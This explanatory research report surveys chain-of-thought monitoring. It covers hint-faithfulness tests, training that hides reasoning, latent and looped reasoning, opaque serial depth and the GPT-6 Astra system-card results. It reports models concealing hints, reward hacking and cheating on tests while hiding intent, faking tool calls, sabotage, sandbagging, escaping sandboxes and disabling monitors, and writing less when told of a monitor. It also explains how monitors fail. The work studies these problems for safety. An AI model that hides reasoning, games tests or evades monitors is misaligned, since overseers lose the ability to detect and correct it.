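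Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted it better than its size did. Models acknowledged a hint 53.9% of the time when it was a user's suggestion, but only 35.5% when it was an earlier answer scripted as their own. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the final answers, so a monitor that reads only the answer would miss most of them.

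These percentages depend heavily on which model judges the transcripts. Redwood Research could not reproduce the original DeepSeek-R1 figures. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the result came close to Anthropic's, but the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same transcripts as far more faithful. In one transcript, R1 considered whether doctors should respect a competent patient's refusal of insulin. It repeatedly concluded that they should (option C) and noted that the leaked grading code accepted only B, then finally answered B. Opus 4.8 counted this as acknowledging the hint, but Claude 3 Opus did not. Both readings are defensible, which makes it hard to justify quoting a single faithfulness score.

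Some findings held up better. All 30 models that Redwood Research tested sometimes followed incorrect hints, contrary to statements in Anthropic's system cards that recent Claude models had largely stopped using hints. All 30 also mentioned a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to 19 points after the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. The gap is mildly reassuring, because a hint that leads a model to a wrong answer is closer to what a monitor needs to catch. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, but OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, which might leave out mentions of the hint.

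Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. Turning a computation spread across a whole network into prose always loses something. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that the hint test had flagged counted as faithful by other measures. Allowing models more computation when answering also raised the share of hints they mentioned, to as much as 90% in some settings. The objection to the word "unfaithful" is fair, but it is less reassuring to a developer, who wants to know if an agent has read the grader's code and used it, even if reasoning that omits this is only incomplete.

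### Whether easy hints need written reasoning

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives a stronger reply, arguing that models must write down long chains of sequential reasoning. A model can use a hint that the answer is A in one forward pass, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. But planning sabotage probably takes enough steps that the model would benefit from using its scratchpad.

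METR first checked three of Anthropic's hints and found that every model it tested could work out the hinted answer without writing out any reasoning. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake record of a software change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR attached the clues to maths problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and kept only problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten. A model that answered correctly had therefore almost certainly used the clue.

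Of the 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex for the model to use without a chain of thought, METR found only three where the model plausibly neither showed how it worked out the clue nor mentioned using it. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, since a model that wrote out the arithmetic would pass even if it claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. The models were unreliable on the stricter test of whether they admitted using a clue, even when the clues were complex.

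The more relevant result for monitoring is that a detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, with a false positive rate of 3.8%. METR gave the detector, OpenAI's o3, the maths problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it whether the model had really solved the problem. It caught 99% of runs even when the clue was simple enough to use in a single forward pass. It probably did so well because it could often notice that the right answer to a very hard problem came without a derivation.

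That advantage may not carry over to real misbehaviour. A biased recommendation or a deliberately weak piece of research may come with adequate reasoning. METR also needed a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and acknowledged that the prompt might have made them mention the clues more often.

Other experiments support the distinction between easy and hard hints. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), the rate at which models acknowledged hints written as equations often exceeded 80%, but for plainly leaked answers it was only 1–3%. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), tested 11 models from six families, following earlier work by Scott Emmons and colleagues on Google's Gemini models. With simple hints, GPT-5.5 silently chose the hinted answer 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no hint. With hints that required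 computation, the largest such increase for any model was 5 points. Dhoot points out that this smaller increase could mean either that the models were unable to follow a complex hint silently or that they were less inclined to follow one at all.

Dhoot then compared how accurately each model could decode different kinds of hint with and without written reasoning. The results depended on both the task and the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply large numbers without writing anything down, while most of the others could not. So a task that requires written reasoning from one model may not require it from that model's successor. When models could have decoded a hint silently, they usually wrote about it anyway, and the rate of concealment did not exceed 30% for any combination of model and task. Much of the protection came from this tendency to write when it wasn't necessary, which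 training could change.

### Silence when the reasoning was necessary

The patient's sex and another clinical attribute influenced the thyroid diagnoses studied by Bürger and colleagues, but the model's chain of thought almost never mentioned their influence. The model needed its chain of thought to reach those diagnoses, so the omissions can't be explained by saying that the text was just an afterthought.

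The patient's sex and the other attribute tested, an entry labelled "query on thyroxine", seem to have influenced the model's answers mostly by biasing the necessary reasoning, which never cited them. The reply could still be defended if the model needed the text to interpret the laboratory results but took the patient's sex into account separately, in a single forward pass. To check, Bürger and colleagues took chains of thought that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the point at which it settled on an answer. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt, kept the existing reasoning and its internal state fixed, and made the model answer immediately. If the attribute acted separately from the reasoning, this should have produced most of its usual effect, but it produced only about 7%. The figure for the thyroxine entry was about 14%.

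The result probably differs from METR's because the model had to use the information differently. Working out a clue takes a series of steps about the clue, which appear in the written reasoning, but a patient's sex can slightly influence many steps that are mainly about something else. A plan to get past a company's security controls seems more like the clue, while a slight bias towards pleasing the user, or towards doing poor work on one kind of project, could be more like the patient's sex. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable only in cases like the clue, but they have not tested this, and nobody has established whether most dangerous behaviour is more like the clue or the patient's sex.

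The method has limits. It relied on another model to judge whether each chain of thought had used an attribute as a reason, though that model agreed with the researchers' labels at least 93% of the time. The experiment can show that a set of responses left out an influence, but not which individual responses did. A model that listed every attribute as an influence would get a perfect score. The researchers tested no model larger than 31 billion parameters.

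### How training changes the text

The clearest way to make a chain of thought less informative is to penalize the model for what it reveals there. In coding experiments by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, an agent penalized this way hid its intent and kept cheating, because it would have lost the reward for passing the tests if it had stopped.

Anwar and colleagues produced an extreme case in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by training it to pass visible tests while evading a monitor. They picked a version that often concealed its failures. It cheated on 86.3% of tasks, and a monitor that read only its chain of thought flagged 1.4% of the cheating.

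Developers now try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally exposed it. At Anthropic, graders could see it in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised Anthropic for this but noted that the company's risk report did not depend much on reading the chain of thought. The post also praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem.

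OpenAI later built a system to scan its training runs for the problem and found that some of its graders, which are language models that score the agent's work, had also been able to read the agent's chain of thought. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, which are complete records of the agent's attempts at a task.

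OpenAI concluded that substantial harm was unlikely. Access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on monitorability. It also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought. All but one used more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

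Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. The reviewer writes that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that news of the accidental grading would otherwise have caused. But an effect too small for OpenAI to detect in the graders could still build up over a very large training run. For example, the model might mention a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader might mark it down only in those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this would be about 15 trajectories per million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model might then learn to stop mentioning the goal, and an average monitorability score would barely change.

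Redwood Research puts the chance that the training suppressed such admissions at around 3%. If it did, the chain of thought would probably still expose an attempt to do something harmful, because the model would have to work out how to do it. But there would be less early evidence that the model had bad goals at all. Outsiders can't settle the question because OpenAI did not disclose how much reinforcement learning it had done. The reviewer thinks the case would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of presenting evidence selectively.

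The reviewer also warns of dangers other than accidental grading. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones, which could pass on bad reasoning habits. Rewards based only on a model's output can also change how it writes its reasoning.

A faulty reward can make monitoring fail even when no grader sees the chain of thought. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* showed this on three tasks. In one, the prompt set a word limit, but the model received a reward for exceeding it. In another, the model was supposed to score two equally good responses equally, but received a higher reward for preferring the one from Gemini. In the third, it received a reward for code that passed only some of the tests.

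The models trained on these faulty rewards cheated in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on correct rewards. A monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged just 18% of the cheating. In the word-limit task, the model would reason about staying within the limit and then write up to three times the allowed length. A monitor that also saw the output could have caught this by counting words, so the finding is most serious for misbehaviour that is hard to recognise from outputs.

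The proposed remedy is to put a description of the reward into the prompt during training. Another language model reads examples that earned different rewards and guesses what earns a higher one. The researchers keep the guess that most helps an untrained model score well. After this training, models wrote things like "We need to produce buggy solution", and monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The guess may be just as useful to developers, who could read it and try to fix the reward.

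Smaller choices in training may also affect whether a model's written reasoning matches its actions. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to reward hack despite instructions not to. One run used a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour. That model learned to cheat with reasoning that did not match its actions, while the model trained without the penalty was open about cheating. The penalty may have favoured respectable-looking text because the original model would have written it. The comparison covers only two runs, so the evidence is weak, but it is worth following up.

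### Text that people struggle to read

The evidence can also be in the chain of thought but hard to understand. Some odd text is merely terse and its meaning is still clear, as when an OpenAI coding agent wrote, "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." In a 2025 study of scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported stranger examples, in which OpenAI's o3 used words such as "overshadow", "disclaim" and "illusions" where their ordinary meanings made little sense. Context sometimes helps. It suggests, for example, that o3 used "autop-run" to mean something like a test harness.

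The evidence on whether illegible reasoning helps models answer questions is mixed. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose made models answer using only the legible parts of their reasoning, and accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests the illegible parts contributed something, although removing text could also confuse a model for other reasons. But across repeated attempts at the same questions, legibility did not correlate with performance. The illegible words could be a private shorthand, or a by-product of training mixed in with words the model needs.

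Readable reasoning does not always affect a model's answer much either. Anwar and colleagues had models continue from longer and longer portions of a chain of thought and checked whether each added passage changed the probability of the final answer by at least ten percentage points. On difficult science questions, only 41.9% of the chains of thought from GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, contained such a passage. On the moral judgements in Scruples, the figure for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B was 15%. Many small changes could still add up, but a fluent explanation does not prove that the model relied on it. Language models can also encode information in innocent-looking text, as Young notes, which could mislead a monitor.

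### Training models to be easier to monitor

Training might make reasoning more informative as well as less. One approach rewards a model whenever a monitor judges it correctly, but the gains have been limited and inconsistent, and developers must know in advance what misbehaviour to look for. Anwar and colleagues instead trained models to write reasoning that carries more information about whatever they then do.

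Their objective is based on conditional mutual information, which measures how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The researchers then calculate how likely each output would be after its own chain of thought and after each of the others:

reward = (1 ÷ output length) × [log P(output | its own reasoning) − log(average P(output | each reasoning in the group))]

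Suppose there are four chains of thought and the output is a single token. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after each of the other three, its average probability is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero, because the reasoning doesn't help predict the output.

A model could raise this reward by inventing a private language, so the method also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. For example, the model incurs a penalty if a sentence that used to lead to honest code now leads to a hack. The method also caps the reward for reasoning that is already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning.

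The researchers applied this to the Qwen model that had learned to cheat and evade a monitor:

| | Cheating | Correct solutions | Recall on cheating | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the full method, undetected cheating fell from roughly 85% of tasks to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. Anwar and colleagues found that it had mainly shifted towards chains of thought that already led to correct code. The monitor also caught more of the remaining cheating, but still missed more than 60% of it. In a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects and obscure its reasoning about them, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant cases, and the share of denials the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to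 93.1%.

The method also partly restored the monitorability that GPT-OSS-120B lost when it was trained to write less. On difficult science questions, it recovered 56.3% of the loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6%. The original loss was small, however. On the science questions, monitorability had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale. The method also improved models that nobody had deliberately degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor predicted whether the response would be safe with 70.2% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases), up from 60.5%. In some other experiments, the reasoning became much longer.

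The objective rewards text that predicts the model's output, but that text may not reveal why the model chose the output. A detailed chain of thought leading to a diagnosis would score well even if it never mentioned that the patient's sex had influenced the diagnosis. The experiments do not directly test for that kind of omission. They also rely mostly on models that the researchers had made hard to monitor, so Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the method would work on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. The researchers also have not tested whether the gains would persist through later training, particularly training that rewards the model for evading a monitor.

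## How a model can reason without writing it down

Training a model to write more informative reasoning can improve only the reasoning it writes down. Every model also does some reasoning in its activations, and developers can build models that do much more of it there. Researchers call reasoning in activations latent reasoning, or neuralese when vectors replace the written chain of thought.

A model can reason more between one written token and the next in four main ways. From least to most opaque, it can do more with each forward pass, have more layers, run some layers repeatedly, or take its own vectors back as input instead of text. The table shows how each change affects a toy model that starts with four layers. The example with repeated layers comes from the blog Astral Codex Ten.

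| Change | Steps before the next written token | Layers passed |
|---|---|---|
| More capable forward pass | 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → token | 4 |
| More layers | 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7 → 8 → token | 8 |
| Middle two layers run three times | 1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4 → token | 8 |
| Vectors fed back, three passes | 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → vector → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → vector → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → token | 12 |

### A better forward pass, or a longer one

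A model can improve at unwritten reasoning without gaining layers. It may learn to recall a result that it used to derive, or to do several steps in parallel. Developers can also train for this. Redwood Research cites a 2024 method by Deng, Choi and Shieber that teaches a model to compute several steps of its chain of thought in a single pass. The model still has the same number of layers and the same limit on how many steps it can do in sequence within a pass, but a monitor can no longer read the steps it used to write out.

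Extra layers raise the limit itself. In the earlier example, a model with 60 layers could not trace a bug through 200 function calls in one pass, because it needed a layer for each call and had no shortcuts. Some problems do have a shortcut. Suppose each function in the program calls exactly one other, and the code shows which one. In one round of computation, the model could combine these facts for every function at once to find where two calls lead. Each further round would double the number of calls it could follow. After eight rounds it could follow 256, enough to reach the bug.

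*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, a transformer whose depth grows with only the logarithm of its input's length can solve two problems that a transformer of fixed depth cannot. The problems are tracking a state that changes with each new symbol and determining whether a path connects two points in a network. Training might not produce these solutions, but the result is a reason not to dismiss small increases in depth. In the example with function calls, doubling the number of rounds from 8 to 16 would let the model handle 65,536 calls instead of 256.

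Other problems probably have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve this problem in general. This is mildly reassuring, since a model would have to do a lot of planning to escape its developers' control.

### Running layers more than once

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, reuses layers before producing each token. The best-known example is Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post on the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Huginn could use 64 loops per token when answering, although it had rarely used that many in training. A developer can therefore adjust the number of loops after training, unlike the number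 of layers in an ordinary model.

Looping, or running a model's layers more than once, makes the model deeper but adds no parameters, so the model has no extra room for knowledge. Astral Codex Ten compares it to giving the same mathematician more time with a problem, when a better-trained mathematician might help more. Running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 layers once, so a developer who worries about the depth of one should also worry about the other.

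Later looped models have mostly used fewer loops. The post on Astra includes a survey of them, but an AI model wrote the survey and the post's author had not read most of the papers, so its details need checking. According to the survey, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops, Ouro used four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, used two. In one set of small experiments, ordinary looped transformers got worse somewhere between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, while a stabilised version could train with up to twelve. The survey suggests that using a few loops is currently most efficient, but it found no direct test at the size of a leading commercial model.

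Looping also seems to need the right training. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes an attempt in October 2026 to add loops to two already trained Qwen models without retraining them. No setting improved either model's score on a broad knowledge test by more than noise, and several made one of the models worse. This was an unreviewed test by one company, and it doesn't show what a model trained with loops could do.

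Hidden computation can sometimes pass through more loops in sequence than the model runs per token. A transformer stores vectors from earlier positions so that attention can look them up later. If each loop looks up only what the same loop stored before, information cannot return to an earlier loop, so the number of loops per token limits the hidden computation. But Huginn also has a memory-saving mode in which different loops share storage. With ten loops and five storage slots, the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. At the next token, the first loop reads the sixth loop's result and can build on it. Over 1,000 tokens, this hidden path could pass through thousands of loops, although no single token gets more than ten. The model would still write a word at every step, but the reasoning would not have to pass through those words.

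### Feeding vectors back in place of text

In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only as a token. Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in December 2024, removes this restriction. After a forward pass, it uses the final layer's vector as the next input instead of choosing a token. It can repeat this for many rounds before writing text again. Each round passes through every layer, so a 100-layer model that did 1,000 rounds would pass through 100,000 layers without producing any text for a monitor to read.

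The coding agent from earlier might have written that the real fix looked difficult and changing the expected value would be quicker. If it worked this way, it would instead produce a series of vectors, each a list of thousands of numbers. The record of its actions would still show the edit to the test, but a developer who wanted to know the reason would have to decode the vectors, which researchers can so far do only in part.

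Several other designs can also hide a model's reasoning. Redwood Research describes models that feed a weighted mixture of possible next words back into themselves, or that write in new symbols with no human meaning. These symbols look like text in the transcript, but training never pushes the model to use them as people use words. An agent could also store activations as memories and read them back later, or exchange them with other agents. The hidden reasoning could then extend across many tasks or agents.

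Vector feedback has been slow to catch on, partly because it is hard to train. Astral Codex Ten points out that transformers learn to reason in words from the enormous amount of human writing in their training data, which includes people working through problems. No similar record exists for reasoning in vectors. Ordinary pretraining is also efficient because the model has the whole text from the start and can learn from every position at once. With vector feedback, each step needs the vector from the step before, so the computer has to do the steps in order.

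### How much a vector can carry

Vector feedback appeals to developers because a vector can hold far more information than a token. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token it writes carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much.

The real difference is smaller because both figures are too high, the vector's by much more. A token usually carries less than 16.6 bits because the text before it makes some words much more likely than others. A network has to work despite small rounding errors, so it can't rely on the last few bits of each number in the vector. These numbers also tend to vary together, so many of them partly repeat one another. Later layers respond only to the patterns they learned to use in training. And the next step could get much of what the vector contains, such as which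 word came last, through attention anyway.

A model could also express the contents of a vector in many words. Even at its full nominal size, the vector in this example holds no more information than about 4,000 tokens. Vector feedback therefore might not enable any reasoning that the model couldn't have written down, but it would let the model skip writing the text that a monitor reads.

### Defining opaque serial depth

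Counting layers is a rough way to compare these designs, since a layer in one model may do much more than a layer in another. Opaque serial depth counts elementary operations instead. To define it exactly, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole computation as a circuit of these operations, each on one or two numbers, and mark the points that people can read, such as the written tokens. For each readable point u, let f_u be the function that computes it from the other readable points that feed into it. Then:

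depth(f_u) = the longest path in the shallowest circuit that computes f_u

opaque serial depth = the largest depth(f_u) over all readable points u

The circuit must also be reasonably small relative to the number of parameters. Otherwise, a gigantic table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a very shallow circuit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to count depth, the number of operations that must happen in a row, using a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a number and then applies a simple function, for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second layer does four multiplications at once, adds the results and applies the function. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the totals, so this layer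 has a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition, for a depth of 3. The network's total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Since the circuit can add numbers in pairs, making a network wider increases its depth only slightly. Repeating a computation increases it much more. The next table shows how depth grows, ignoring constant factors, in a model with L layers, vectors of D numbers and a text of T tokens:

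| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network that passes a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Vector feedback for R rounds | R × L × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that lasts across separate queries | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

These results depend on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can use a point to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or how strongly training pushed that point to resemble human writing. Both checks involve judgement. Redwood Research proposes a more specific version, called NLS depth, in which a point counts as readable only if it outputs text that the model learned to produce in pretraining. The point doesn't count if the developer adds new symbols or converts the text into a code for another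 kind of data, or if training adjusts the output as a continuous quantity, through small changes, as it does with the vectors in Coconut.

Under this definition, ordinary later training does not change a model's NLS depth, even if reinforcement learning makes its chain of thought illegible. Redwood Research defined depth this way so that a developer can calculate it for a planned model before training. But a model with a low NLS depth may therefore still be hard to monitor, so the measure cannot replace direct tests of monitorability.

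For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives this approximate formula, with the logarithms rounded up:

NLS depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂(vector size) + log₂(text length) + 17)

A model with 100 layers, vectors of 16,384 numbers and a text of about a million tokens would have a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Running all its layers twice for each token would double its depth to 18,600, while 1,000 rounds of vector feedback would instead raise it from 9,300 to 9.3 million. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

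People also disagree about real models because they choose different readable points. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma drafts many words in parallel and revises them over several steps, passing vectors as well as words from each step to the next. Redwood Research considers it a high-depth model because of the vectors. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) argues that the model keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, but warns that this might not hold for later models with different designs or more reinforcement learning.

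### Why depth is only an upper limit

Depth limits how many hidden steps a model can take in sequence, but the model need not use all of that depth. In the example with 100,000 layers, every round after the first could copy the vector unchanged, and the calculated depth would be the same. Researchers have to test the model itself to find out how many useful steps it takes, or whether any of them involve scheming.

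The calculated figures are often too high as well, because finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually impractical. For the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 5,728 with an automatic calculator and 4,490 by hand, and an even shallower circuit might exist. Redwood Research also found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for its number of layers. Redwood attributes this to its own definition of depth, because the extra depth comes from long sequences of very small calculations.

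A high limit only leaves open the possibility of a long hidden plan, but a low one is still useful because it can rule such a plan out. It is hard to decide how low the limit has to be. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed treating a model as reasoning mainly in text if no hidden path exceeds 100,000 operations. He estimated that one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so a model like it could loop 250 times and still qualify. Roger's count is clearly much coarser than the one that gave 4,490 for a small Gemma model, so a threshold set with one method doesn't apply to the other.

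Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks such limits are far too high. Experts in circuit complexity told him that a depth limit has to be very low to rule out much, and he calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The example with function calls supports his view, since eight rounds were enough to follow 256 calls. But that example had an ideal shortcut, and nobody knows how many steps in a real plan to evade a monitor would have one.

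### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing Astra, *The Information* reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Hashim notes that the claim came from an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". *The Information* also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

OpenAI has confirmed less than this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph for its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses loops. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to the post. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) presents the looping as fact and reports that Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about the architecture. In the widely quoted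 text of the post, Pachocki promises only an explanation of why chain-of-thought monitoring is getting harder.

OpenAI has not published how many layers GPT-4 or Astra has, or how many loops Astra uses. The post on Astra's architecture gives a guess of three or four loops, and Astral Codex Ten uses 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra only as an illustration. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is no deeper than an ordinary transformer with twice GPT-4's layers, and it still has to write down long chains of reasoning. It is unclear from his statement whether he measured depth for one token or over a whole response. The difference matters if Astra's loops share storage, as Huginn's can, because the hidden path could then grow with each token.

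Many critics were more worried about what might come next. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt first said that the report, if true, might be the worst development yet for AI safety. After Pachocki's reply, he welcomed the information about depth but pointed out that OpenAI might have chosen a low number of loops that it could easily raise. He asked whether Astra could run with many more loops, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether its design would naturally lead to much deeper models later. Pachocki's figure doesn't settle either question. Huginn can run with different numbers of loops, but the failures with other models suggest that this works only within a range that training has prepared. How worried to be about OpenAI adding loops to Astra therefore depends on how the company trained it, which outsiders don't know.

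Several experts told Kahn that they feared OpenAI would make the technique normal and that other companies would take it further, until models wrote down little of their reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. The fear has some economic basis, because adding layers to an ordinary model makes it slower and more expensive to pretrain, while a developer could train a looped model mostly with a few loops and add more later. But if extra loops soon stop helping, as the survey of looped models hints, competition alone might not lead companies to take the technique much further.

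Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that loops are the reason for Astra's shorter reasoning. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese translation of his article, he thinks a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so backtracks less. He points out that OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to perform about as well, and nobody calls Sol less interpretable for that reason. This is a good argument against attributing all of the shortening to the architecture. It is less reassuring for monitoring, because a more capable forward pass also removes text that a monitor could have used. It also doesn't cover what would happen with many more loops.

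How much hidden reasoning would be dangerous depends on the easiest way past a monitor. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents faked some of their own tool calls, so the transcript showed commands and results that were not real. Greenblatt argues that agents able to do extensive latent reasoning could have used this trick to build an elaborate false story with no sign of it in their written reasoning. According to a guess in the post on Astra's architecture, twice GPT-4's depth would not be enough to devise a reliable version of the trick, but 10 or 20 times might be. No experiment supports these numbers, but they suggest that the dangerous amount could be much lower than what a model would need to plan its whole escape without writing anything.

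Pachocki called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons that do not depend on architecture. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

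## How detection changed as models wrote less

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how much harder GPT-6 Astra was to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors still caught nearly all of Astra's misbehaviour when it left obvious traces in the model's actions, but they did much worse when the evidence could only come from its reasoning.

### When nobody asked the model to hide anything

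OpenAI first ran the evaluations that Guan and colleagues designed, plus some newer ones, without giving the models any reason to evade a monitor. Sol monitored both models. The scores are again g-mean².

Averaged across the tests, the CoT-only monitor scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, and the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. The full-context monitor also scored lower on Astra at most lengths, while the action-only monitor scored higher on Astra. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than the one that could read only actions.

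Most of the loss in detection came from brevity. At the same effort setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. At medium effort, it scored lower on almost every test. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed on three tests: one with a hidden side task, one with coding problems that invite cheating, and one on whether the model had used a piece of evidence in a health question. This comparison helps explain the loss but doesn't reduce it in practice, because a developer can monitor only what the model writes.

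On two other tests, Astra stayed harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. One involved destructive actions, and the other was the test in which a patient suggests a diagnosis, where GPT-5.5 had already regressed. In its chain of thought, Astra gave reasons for the suggested answer as though it had reached that answer independently. Bürger and colleagues found something similar with the patient's sex, and longer reasoning does not seem to fix the problem.

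Astra's wording also changed. On the coding problems, it often described a forbidden workaround as a normal way of organising the code, while Sol's wording made it clearer that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment, and attributes most of the remaining gap on short chains of thought to the monitor's boundary between cheating and honest work.

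The improvement in action-only monitoring is only partly reassuring. On two tests, monitoring improved because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint or suggestion that had influenced them. On the test with a hidden side task, it improved because Astra concealed stolen figures less skilfully than Sol did, and that gain could easily disappear with a successor that conceals them better.

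### When the model had a reason to hide

In the adversarial tests, OpenAI told the models to do something harmful in an isolated environment and, in most cases, to avoid detection. It hid these instructions from the monitors. The table shows how well the monitors caught Astra.

| What OpenAI told Astra to do | CoT-only monitor | Monitor that also read actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy server | Caught 100% | Caught 100% |
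| Attack the decoy, knowing that a monitor was reading its reasoning | Caught substantially fewer | Caught 100% |
| Secretly sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems during a coding task | Missed far more than with Sol | Missed almost none |
| Secretly escape a sandbox and disable a monitor | Missed some, mostly at low effort | Missed none |
| Secretly underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge | Caught under 11% | Caught almost none |
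| Secretly underperform on coding tasks | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |

The decoy test gives the clearest evidence that Astra writes less reasoning when told about a monitor. Astra seldom attacked the decoy on its own, so OpenAI instructed it to do so. When OpenAI also mentioned the monitor, without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less reasoning. In some successful attacks at the highest effort settings, it wrote none. OpenAI had not seen Sol try to evade a monitor merely because it knew about one.

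Mentioning the monitor made little difference to recall, however, when OpenAI told Astra to underperform on the knowledge questions. OpenAI had also told Astra to attack the decoy, so the experiment does not show that Astra would hide an attack it had chosen to make.

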